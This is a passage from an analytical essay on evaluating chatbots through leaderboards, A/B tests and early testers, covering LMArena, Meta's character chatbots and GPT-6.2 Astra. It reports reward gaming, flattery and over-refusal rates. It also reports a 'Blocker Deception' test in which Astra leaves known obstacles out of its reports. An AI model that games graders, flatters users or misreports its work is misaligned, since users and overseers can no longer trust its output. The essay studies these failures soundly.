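| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's claim of a 112% gain comes from the first and last win rates. Arena fairly objected that this figure does not apply to its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters. If voters agreed with GPT-4o, the gain would equal about 200 points on the site's scale, but the experiment didn't test whether they do. The flat exam scores are also weak evidence that the model learned nothing generally useful, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't test how well a model writes an answer.

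The data may still help a company prepare for the vote, because visitors often repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The prompts also differ from much commercial use. Visitors are disproportionately software developers, and a public sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

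### How much of the best score is luck

A company that tests many variants and releases the top scorer will tend to overestimate how good that variant is. Every score contains some random error, and the top scorer is likely to be a variant whose error raised its score.

Suppose a company tests 25 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly what 1,200 votes give. The highest of 25 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant will therefore look about 20 points better than it is. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks with the square root of the number of votes:

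| Equally good variants | Overestimate with 1,200 votes each | Overestimate with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 25 | 20 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

Arena's own simulation of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each found an overestimate of about 11 points. The table shows 14 because its calculation leaves out ties, which make scores less noisy.

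Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069. Arena rightly replied that the gap is ordinary noise, since the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck. Noise this small cannot plausibly explain Maverick's fall to 32nd place.

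The two sides disagreed more sharply over a simulation in which the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the average. A summary in the same paper still gives a lead of 100 points for ten variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the site's technical note on an earlier version, objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily and confused luck with real differences between variants. A 50-point lead among 20 variants implies a spread of about 27 points. With 1,000 votes per variant, voting noise alone would produce a spread of only about 11 points, so most of the simulated gain came from variants that voters really did prefer.

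Both kinds of gain can occur together. Suppose the true scores of the 25 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and voting noise also has a standard deviation of 10. The combined spread is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, so the winner will score about 28 points above the average, with half of that lead coming from a better true score and half from luck.

Collecting new votes after a model's release reduces or removes the part of its score that came from luck in testing. If the site pools 1,200 test votes with 1,200 new ones, a 20-point overestimate falls to 10, and if it discards the test votes, the overestimate disappears. This is Arena's strongest answer to the charge that private testing inflates scores. Arena also argues, with good reason, that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. A developer with several nearly equal candidates has to choose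 somehow, and thousands of blind votes on people's own questions are better evidence than an engineer's intuition.

But the real half of the lead shows only that voters prefer the variant. If they prefer it because it flatters them or uses more emojis, new votes will show the same preference, just as OpenAI's A/B test confirmed the preference for HH. LMArena considers it positive when models "optimize for millions of people's preferences", but whether that is good depends on what voters reward.

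Arena also replied that it never let companies report their highest test score, because it publishes only the score of the model they release. Willison found this disappointing, since a company can still use those scores to choose which model to release and leave the other scores unpublished. If readers knew that a model was the best of 27 versions, they could at least discount its early score.

The charge of favouritism is harder to settle. Arena says any company could test as many variants as the site could handle, and that Cohere itself had nine pre-release tests in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four private Cohere variants on the main leaderboard, all submitted for their study, and found none from academic laboratories. The site had published its testing procedure in 2024, so the practice was not secret. But Arena promised to state explicitly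 that companies may test several variants, which suggests its earlier rules had not made this clear.

### Separating style from substance

The site's researchers had studied what the votes reward since 2024. In Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the method is style control, which estimates how much length and formatting contribute to a model's wins. For length alone, the extended formula is

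log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ × (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B)

Here β is a model's strength after accounting for length, L is the length of its answer, and γ measures how strongly voters favour longer answers. The site estimates the β values and γ together from the votes. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one.

Suppose model A writes 300 words whenever model B writes 100, and A wins 55% of the time. The length term is the difference in length divided by the combined length, 200/400, or 0.5. If γ is 0.3, length contributes 0.15 of the 0.20 log-odds that correspond to a 55% win rate. The remaining 0.05 reflects A's other qualities, and A's lead falls from 35 rating points to 9 after adjusting for length.

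The full version of style control also counts headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With style control applied, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

The method can overcorrect, because an answer may be longer for a good reason, such as explaining each step of a proof. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials. It can also undercorrect, because it adjusts only for features that somebody has thought to count. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and tone, which a language model labelled, and the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though some of that advantage may arise because cheerful models are also better. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time,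 perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

### The rules in 2026

The site's rules now address the Maverick problem. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a score published shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the site removes the model until it can be retested. A model tested under a code name stays marked "preliminary" after release until it has enough fresh votes. The site also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles.

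The site has not made two further changes that Singh and colleagues requested: publishing the scores of all private variants and limiting how many a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Companies may still test several variants, as capacity allows, and receive the results privately. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let a company choose the system prompt for its public model, so the model could still have responded to voters in a different manner than it did to users elsewhere. The later rules no longer mention this option.

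Arena also has more money at stake. OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models, according to LMArena (2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that paid evaluations now bring in about $100 million a year. A business that earns money from the companies it ranks has a reason to please them, though it would have little to sell if people stopped trusting the rankings.

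Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site has turned 10% of ordinary chats into battles partway through since March 2026, and has counted the resulting votes since May. These battles tend to involve longer and harder requests, but they brought two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company had made the model that wrote the earlier replies. The site now estimates both effects and adjusts for them, much as it does for length.

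In June, Arena added a ranking for longer tasks, which uses signals such as whether people download the finished files or ask the model to try again. These signals need correcting too. One originally rewarded models for fixing a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistake got no credit. Arena changed this signal in September to count every turn it could judge.

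## Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots, 2024 to 2025

In the fifteen months before Llama 4 came out, Meta was also tuning its AI characters. People talk to these characters largely for company and amusement, so Meta judged each version by how much people used it. Nie and colleagues report results for all fifteen versions, including one that failed, in enough detail for outsiders to check the conclusions against the figures.

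### Seven versions before the launch and eight after it

Until the public launch in July 2024, Meta relied mostly on annotators, who chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. Meta then continued the chat with one of the two replies at random, so that the conversation wouldn't drift towards either model's strengths. Each version won only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons with its predecessor, but these small gains added up. Version 2 won 38.5% of comparisons with GPT-4o. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the next five wins should have raised this to about 45%, and version 7 won 46.2%.

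Meta used two measures in its A/B tests. Engagement breadth is the share of days in the test week on which the average user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of use, apparently counted in messages sent, among people who used the characters at all. Depth can mislead on its own. Suppose 50 people send 100 messages a week each and another 50 send 10 each, for an average of 55. If a new version drives away 20 of the light users, the average among those who remain rises to 66, a gain of 20%, although nobody sends more messages. Breadth would fall, so it helps to look at both.

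Before the launch, Meta ran small A/B tests of versions 2, 3 and 4. Depth rose by 3.2%, 2.6% and 2.1%, but the margins of error were about as large as the gains. For version 4, the true effect could have been anything from a fall of 1.7% to a rise of 6%. The three tests are more convincing together, with an average gain, weighted by precision, of 2.7% per version, give or take 1.6 points.

The tests after the launch were mostly more precise. The table shows each change relative to the previous version, with its 95% margin of error. The last two columns give the reward model's win rate, which is how often it scored the new version's reply above the old version's.

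| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
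| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved engagement, which is true of breadth and depth taken separately. Version 8 reduced breadth and version 12 reduced depth, so six versions improved both, but only four of them by more than chance would explain.

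Some of the gains also had little to do with feedback on how the characters talked. Version 9 let users ask for pictures. When Meta tested this feature against text-only characters, breadth rose by 1.7%, as much as version 9's whole gain. In version 10 the characters began sending pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for the improvement.

### One cycle, from conversations to an A/B test

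Each cycle began with conversations from employees and specialists who were trying out the characters, and from the public. Automatic filters were meant to remove anything that could identify a person.

To decide which conversations to train on, Meta then generated several replies to each prompt and chose the prompts where the reward model's scores varied most. If the replies score 1, 3 and 5 out of 5, the model can already write a good reply and training can make it do so more often, whereas if they all score 2, training has nothing better to reinforce. Choosing the conversations where the current model's replies scored lowest selected role-play and romantic chats about four times too often, because the reward model gave low scores to long conversations regardless of the quality of the reply.

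Annotators compared replies mainly for how engaging they were. They also marked replies that broke a character's instructions and rewrote some of them. To find out how many annotators each comparison needs, Meta had three people judge the same pairs. When the researchers checked a reward model against one randomly picked annotator's choice, training seemed to barely help, raising accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised it from 66.8% to 71.0%.

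Noise in the labels can explain the difference. If a share e of the test labels is wrong, the measured gain in accuracy is the real gain multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 35% of labels wrong, a gain of 4 points would look like 1.2. Errors in the training labels did less damage because they partly cancel out over many examples. Reward models trained on single annotators' choices did about as well as those trained only on unanimous ones. A company can therefore save money by having one person label each training pair, as long as several people label each test pair. However, a test of only unanimous pairs leaves out the cases where people really want different things.

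Meta trained two kinds of reward model, one that scored a single reply and one that compared two. It then used them to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, a model wrote several replies, and the team kept the highest-scoring one if it passed a threshold. Some of these examples came from a model with 405 billion parameters, although Meta served users only the cheaper 70-billion-parameter version. Meta then trained the model briefly on pairs of better and worse replies, mainly to make urgent fixes to safety and style.

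Reinforcement learning came last. Given a conversation so far, the model learned to write a next reply that would score well. This was much simpler than simulating whole conversations, but it didn't directly reward the model for how the conversation went afterward.

The team also watched for habits that training might exaggerate, such as long replies, lists and emojis. In one experiment, the researchers deleted all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not affect the score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. Language models imitate the style of the conversation so far, and the earlier turns contained emojis, so the researchers also had to clean up the conversations.

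Before a release, Meta compared the candidate with the current version using annotators, reward models and automatic checks for problems such as a preachy tone. It also ran standard academic tests to see which abilities the characters had lost. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of hard maths problems and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 68.0% and 86.0% for Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size. By version 14, the maths score had partly recovered to 58.7%, but the programming score had fallen to 55.8%. Meta may have considered the lower programming score acceptable because few people ask a fictional character to write code. Candidates that also passed the safety reviews went into the week-long A/B test.

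### Version 12 and the limits of a reward model

From version 8 to version 11, the win rate on user traffic rose every time. It reached 70.7% with version 12, apparently the biggest improvement yet. On internal traffic, however, it dropped to 43.7%, meaning that the reward model more often scored version 11's replies higher. The A/B test found no change in breadth and a 2.9% fall in depth, just outside the margin of error.

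Nie and colleagues diagnosed reward overfitting. The high win rate was itself suspicious. Before the launch, annotators had never preferred a new version to its predecessor more than 52.5% of the time, and one month's work seldom improves a chatbot enough for a reliable judge to prefer the new version 70% of the time.

The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. It aims for a win rate of about 60%, with 65% as the ceiling.

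The evidence for the ceiling is thin. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed under it, but their own table gives version 14 a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, and version 11, which was also above 65%, had an 18.2% gain in depth. A strict ceiling would have blocked these two releases, which were among the best, along with the failure. The gap between the win rates better distinguishes the failure from the other versions. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and less than 6 in either direction for the rest. But with only one failure among these eight versions, any rule that fits them may do so by chance.

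Among the seven versions other than version 12, a higher win rate on user traffic tended to go with a larger gain in depth, with a correlation of about 0.55. Including version 12 lowers the correlation to about 0.1.

Nie and colleagues also link the failure to too many emojis, and changed their instructions to annotators afterwards. The link is hard to confirm because their table shows emojis in a smaller share of replies from version 12 (16.7%) than from version 8 (22.7%), though the version 12 replies that had emojis may have had more of them.

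### Why Meta kept clicks out of reinforcement learning

Meta could have avoided relying on annotators' taste by rewarding the model for what users did. The team built models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. In a small trial, these mostly agreed with the ordinary reward model about which versions were better. But the researchers found four biases that reinforcement learning could exploit:

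- Users often ignore a clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the final answer. A model that learns from thumbs-up will therefore tend to give a long answer when it should first ask what the user means.
- The clustering of thumbs-up at the end of conversations lets the model earn more of them with pleasantries.
- The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varies a lot between uses, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict clicks fairly well by recognising the use, without judging the reply at all.
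- A user who is already pleased may click whatever comes next, so a reply gets credit for the mood that earlier replies created.

In another experiment, Meta trained on such a signal anyway. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions people gave to replies from Meta AI, the company's general assistant. About one reply in a thousand received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). They gave the heart model a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and compared the three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each.

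With the highest weight, the rate of hearts rose by 28%, or 280 more per million replies. The helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the number of follow-up questions fell by about half. The share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, or about 21,000 more per million. In one example, a user greeted the assistant and it replied that it had been nice chatting.

The goodbyes can't account for much of the increase in hearts. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so if another 2% of all messages contained the word, the number of hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from the model's more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

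Before anyone trained on it, the same reward model had predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. A prediction of clicks can therefore help compare versions if nobody has trained them to raise the predicted number.

For the characters, Nie and colleagues used the predictions of users' reactions only as additional scores when ranking candidate replies for fine-tuning. This should be safer, since the ranking can only pick replies that an existing model has already written, though repeated selection is still risky. Han and colleagues also kept the best of four replies, but they repeated this for about 10,000 training steps, so even a slight preference for hearts could build up. Meta's characters are probably protected because they went through fewer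 rounds of selection and the ranking also used other scores.

### Preference data that went stale within a month

Meta collected new comparisons roughly every month and retrained its reward models on all the comparisons it had so far. Nie and colleagues tested each reward model on earlier and later batches. The table shows how often each model picked the reply that annotators preferred in live chats.

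| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September reward model did little better than chance on comparisons from only 25 days later. Reward models did somewhat better on replies to fixed conversations, with 55% to 62% accuracy on later batches and more than 72% on their newest training batch.

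The replies are more likely to have changed than people's tastes. If tastes had drifted gradually, the September model should have done worse on the December batch than on the October one, but it did slightly better. Meta had also kept its instructions to annotators nearly constant. Each batch probably contained replies from newer models that wrote differently, and a reward model trained on older replies had not learned to tell good from bad among the new ones. It may also have picked up quirks of a particular batch, such as its mix of prompts.

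Meta uses reward models to judge whether each new version is better than the old one, but these models have had the least chance to learn from the new version's replies. The reward model trained up to 18 November, a week before version 12 came out, was right on only 54.6% of live-chat comparisons in the next batch. Nie and colleagues don't state which reward model they used for version 12, so this low accuracy is only a possible contributor to that version's failure.

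Meta also tested whether the age of the prompts mattered by training the same model once on prompts from its latest version's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. A company that collects preferences during a preview and then changes the model substantially before launch should expect much of that data to have lost its value.

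### The Hindi replies

Clear faults were easier to fix than matters of taste. Meta's fix for chatbots that replied to Hindi speakers in English cut failures from 75% to 1.5% on a hard test set. It also cut unrequested English translations from 64.4% to 1.1%.

The team also collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model's bias towards English. Otherwise, reinforcement learning would have pushed the characters back towards English after fine-tuning had taught them to use Hindi.

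On a broader set of Hindi prompts from India, version 13 replied in the user's language 62% of the time, and 45% of the time when users typed in Latin letters. By version 15, these rates had risen to 86% and 87%. About one reply in seven was still in the wrong language, far more than on the supposedly harder test set. The harder set may have resembled the examples in the repair data, or the broader set may have included people who mix languages. For Spanish, the match rate rose from 58% to 98%.

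Version 13 had the largest gain in depth of all fifteen versions, even though it got the language wrong for more than half of the Hindi prompts written in Latin letters. Nie and colleagues give no language figures for the twelve earlier versions. The team also more than halved the rate at which characters got stuck repeating themselves, partly by penalising very long replies during training.

### Does more engagement mean better company?

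The main objection to Meta's approach is that people can use a chatbot more without benefiting from it. Version 13's users sent about 19% more messages, perhaps because the characters had become better company or because users found it harder to stop talking to them.

There is a reasonable case for using engagement here, since these characters exist for entertainment and people usually go back to a game or a novel because they enjoy it. Users are likely to leave a character that lectures them or refuses a harmless request, so pursuing engagement also gives developers a reason to fix some real faults. Nie and colleagues also tracked other things, including safety violations and how well the model obeyed a character's instructions. In their table, needless refusals on user traffic fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. Their text gives much lower figures but also reports a large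 fall.

None of this measures whether people were better off. The results for the fifteen versions include no survey of users' loneliness, their friendships or whether they were glad of the time they had spent, and no test for sycophancy, although Nie and colleagues mention ChatGPT's trouble with it. Replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and cooperative replies from 75% in version 3 to 91% in version 8. These figures would rise whether the characters had become friendlier or more flattering.

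The A/B test revealed the problem with version 12 because users' behaviour did not depend on the reward model's mistakes. It would not have revealed flattery, which may have helped OpenAI's April 2025 update win its own A/B test.

A controlled experiment gives some idea of what Meta's tests could miss. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B, the model from which Meta also trained its characters. They altered its internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" (expressing emotion, talking about itself and expressing personal interest in the user). They randomly assigned versions ranging from very cool to very warm to 2,028 British adults, who chatted with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

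In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cool ones. If the change was steady, a test that stopped after five sessions would have shown an average lead of about 10 points, more than twice the lead at the end of the month. Participants never found the warmer versions more helpful.

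Users of the warmer versions, however, showed more attachment: they felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a cooler one, one more person fell into this group.

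After four weeks, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health, and the margin of error excludes an average effect of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. It also had no clear effect on loneliness and social connection. This comparison used only warm and cool chatbots, so it doesn't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than talking to nobody. An average over the general population could also hide benefits for very lonely people or harm to vulnerable ones. Because participants were supposed to return every weekday, the experiment can't show who would have stopped talking to a cooler character.

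Meta cannot count on users to reject excessive warmth before it becomes a problem. Participants disliked the warmest version, but they found a moderately warm one the most engaging, and it also produced the strongest attachment. A company that adjusted warmth to maximise engagement would probably settle near that level.

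## Invited testers before launch in 2026

Meta could try each version of its characters on a random sample of users for a week. Before releasing a flagship model for professional work, companies often instead ask a few firms and individuals to use it for a few days and report what they think. In February 2026, Anthropic invited business customers to try Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI gave a group of approved partners access to GPT-5.6 in June. Before launching GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it gave early access to people who publish reviews.

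### Four firms try Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four customers spent their days of early access. Harvey makes software for lawyers, Shopify makes software for online shops, and bolt.new and Lovable let people build apps by describing them. All four wanted to know where the model was strong, where it failed, and whether they could offer it to their own customers on launch day.

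Harvey tested Opus 4.6 on BigLaw Bench, its own benchmark of legal work, and had experienced lawyers try the model. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass 90% on the benchmark, scoring 90.2%. Bolt.new ran automatic tests of bug fixing, design and understanding of existing code, and had developers build test apps by hand. Lovable combined benchmarks with hands-on "vibe checks", and Shopify's engineers used the model in planning routines they had already built around Claude.

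Testers at bolt.new kept their first impressions to themselves so that they wouldn't bias each other. This takes no extra work and can make a small group much more informative. Suppose five engineers each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a new model is better than the old one. If they judge independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If four of them adopt the opinion of whoever writes first, the group is right only 70% of the time, yet the verdict looks unanimous. Keeping impressions private doesn't help with a bias that the engineers already share. They all build the same kind of software, so none would be likely to notice if the model had become worse at, say, explaining a tenancy agreement.

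All four firms gave the model their hardest problems first. One bolt.new developer had a bug that the previous model had failed to fix in at least five attempts. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first try. The program was running eight searches at once, and other queries were bypassing a limit on how often it could request data.

Such cases favour a new model even when it is no better. Suppose the old and new models each fix a hard bug in 20% of attempts. The old model will fail to fix about a third of these bugs in five attempts, and the new model will fix one in five of those on its first try. The old model would do equally well on a sixth attempt, but it isn't given one. The developer at bolt.new may have seen a real improvement, but confirming it would require running both models several times on the same bugs. Testers also can't tell from hard problems whether a model has become worse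 at easy ones.

Anthropic writes that the testers' assessments directly shape the version it ships. It acknowledges that some of the feedback was less than glowing, but doesn't describe any specific complaint or resulting change. A few days is too short for a cycle of data collection and retraining like Meta's, which took about a month, but long enough to rewrite a system prompt or choose a different checkpoint. Anthropic's statement that testers inform "what version of the model" it ships would fit a choice between checkpoints, but this is a guess.

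Ben Lafferty, an engineer at Shopify, had the model translate a large code library from one programming language to another. He said this was one of the first early access periods in which he had no substantial feedback to give Anthropic.

His colleague Paulo Arruda asked the model to move an item from one page to another menu. It did so and added many details he hadn't asked for, which delighted him. Another user might have had to spend time removing them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety tests, treats a similar tendency as a fault. In coding tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Praise like Arruda's is therefore a poor guide to whether a company should train a model to take more initiative.

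### GPT-5.6 and the users nobody invited

At the US government's request, OpenAI limited the June preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners. OpenAI rated the models' capabilities in cybersecurity and biology as "High", the level at which its rules require extra safeguards. The partners were therefore chosen on security grounds and were not meant to resemble GPT-5.6's later users.

Partners like these can be useful for testing safety filters. The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones did, and OpenAI acknowledges that they sometimes interfere with harmless work. A firm whose engineers fix security holes will soon run into such mistakes. On release, OpenAI let users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model. It said it was starting conservatively and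 would improve the safeguards as it learned from real use, so much of the feedback on them had to come from ordinary users after the launch.

OpenAI also estimated how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave with those users without giving them access. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. Automatic graders then checked the replies for forbidden content. From the results, OpenAI predicted that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. It also predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while forbidden responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

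Only these two changes were statistically significant, and the standard was lenient. OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for testing several categories. Testing ten categories this way would produce one false alarm on average, even if nothing had really changed.

Even so, twenty partners could hardly have detected differences this small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 235,000 replies from each model. The conversations would also have to include people who ask for such content, which programmers rarely do at work.

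The simulation has a different weakness, because its users were writing to GPT-5.5 and never read the new model's replies. OpenAI can use it to estimate how often a model will break a rule, but not to learn whether people will find the model tiresome to work with, which was the main complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra five months later.

### The reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its September predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked it second overall, with 62 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65.

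The reviews were much less favourable. Eight minutes after the launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). Theo Browne, who has a large following among software developers, published a long post about why he hated it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who is usually patient with new models, found it very erratic and odd. He considered it OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 to show no clear progress.

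The early testers' complaints were similar. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that they found the models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on tasks too soon and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to understand. Browne posted a case in which days of attempted improvements reportedly left a coding project performing worse than before.

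Early testers also praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed, for unconventional solutions and for impressive 3D work. Both sets of reports can be accurate. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, explains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, so people who can specify a task exactly get good results. Mowshowitz adds that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If OpenAI used such graders in training, reward overfitting could explain why the summaries were hard for people to read, but nobody has shown that this was the cause.

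OpenAI claims in its launch post that Astra's writing is more direct and has less filler. That claim is about documents such as memos and slides, while the testers complained about the model's reports on its own work, so the two don't contradict each other.

### Which version had the testers used?

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, and he believed some reviewers had missed them. He may be right about some of the reviews. Shumer, for example, could not have done much testing in the eight minutes after launch, so he probably based his opinion on an earlier version.

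But in the statements that Keverenge and Mowshowitz report, OpenAI did not identify a complaint that these changes had fixed. Sottiaux conceded that creative taste and ease of use still needed work. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had more to do to make the models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in upcoming releases. Neither man would have had much reason to mention these shortcomings if the late changes had fixed the main problems.

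People who first tried Astra after the launch had the final version, so their opinions are a test of Sottiaux's explanation. Ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz judged that the feedback was still mostly negative. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't strong, because he was summarising what people had chosen to post. Some of them had probably read the early reviews before forming an opinion, and nobody can enforce bolt.new's rule on a public website.

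When a model changes during a preview, praise becomes outdated along with criticism. A change that stops the model from looping may also make it less willing to try the unconventional solutions that some testers liked. Testers have also used the released version least. Suppose they hold 3,000 sessions, spread evenly over two weeks, and the company makes its last change three and a half days before launch. Only 750 sessions involve the final version. If a particular fault appears in none of them, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 250 on its rate, four times the limit from 3,000 fault-free sessions.

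A company could freeze the model for the whole preview, but then it couldn't act on the feedback until afterwards. If it keeps updating the model, it can record which checkpoint each complaint concerns, save the tester's prompt and files, and rerun the task on the final version. One successful run is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. If a task used to stall on one run in three, a single run would go smoothly 67% of the time even without a fix, but ten smooth runs in a row would happen less than 2% of the time.

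This works for tasks that take minutes, but Browne's project went wrong over several days. A company that changes the model three days before launch can't repeat such a task even once before release. Retraining would take even longer, because engineers would first need examples of long tasks going well or a reward signal that detects when one has stalled.

### The obstacles that Astra left out

OpenAI's own tests support part of what the testers reported. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", which measures how often the model's final response omits an obstacle it knew about. For instance, a model that could not open one of three files might present its analysis as finished and not mention the unopened file. The rate was 22.28% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra. According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new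 models otherwise performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour the developers did not intend.

The test does not measure loops or readability, so it can't confirm or refute those complaints. It fits better with the complaint that Astra gave up too soon. When a model stops at an obstacle and doesn't mention it, the user receives a report that looks complete and later discovers that part of the work is missing. But the test measures only how often Astra leaves a known obstacle out of its report, so it doesn't show how often Astra stops early.

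The figure also doesn't mean that 22% of Astra's reports in ordinary use are misleading, because many jobs involve no obstacle. If one job in ten involved an obstacle, and the test rates held for those jobs, about 2.2% of all reports would omit one, up from 1.1%. If OpenAI ran the test before the last changes to the model, the figure, like the early reviews, may not describe the released version.

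Invited testers would have had an 80% chance of detecting this difference if they had run about 170 jobs that involve an obstacle once with each model. But they would have had to check the work itself, because a reader can't see from a report what the model left out. An unreadable summary is obvious immediately, so the balance of complaints probably understates how common incomplete reports were compared with unreadable ones.

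### What testers stand to gain or lose

Early access is valuable even without the free use of the model that often comes with it. A firm like Lovable can offer a new model to its customers on launch day, while a competitor without early access still has to test it. Testers who hope to be invited again therefore have a reason to soften their criticism.

Firms that build their products on Claude also have little reason to tell the public that Claude is flawed. Anthropic quotes bolt.new's vice president of marketing, among others, praising Opus 4.6's reasoning. These firms may be much blunter in private, because they depend on the model and want Anthropic to fix it. Their public praise is therefore weak evidence of what they told the company. Anthropic also chose which remarks to publish. If only four of twenty firms it asked had been happy, it could still have published an article quoting just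 those four.

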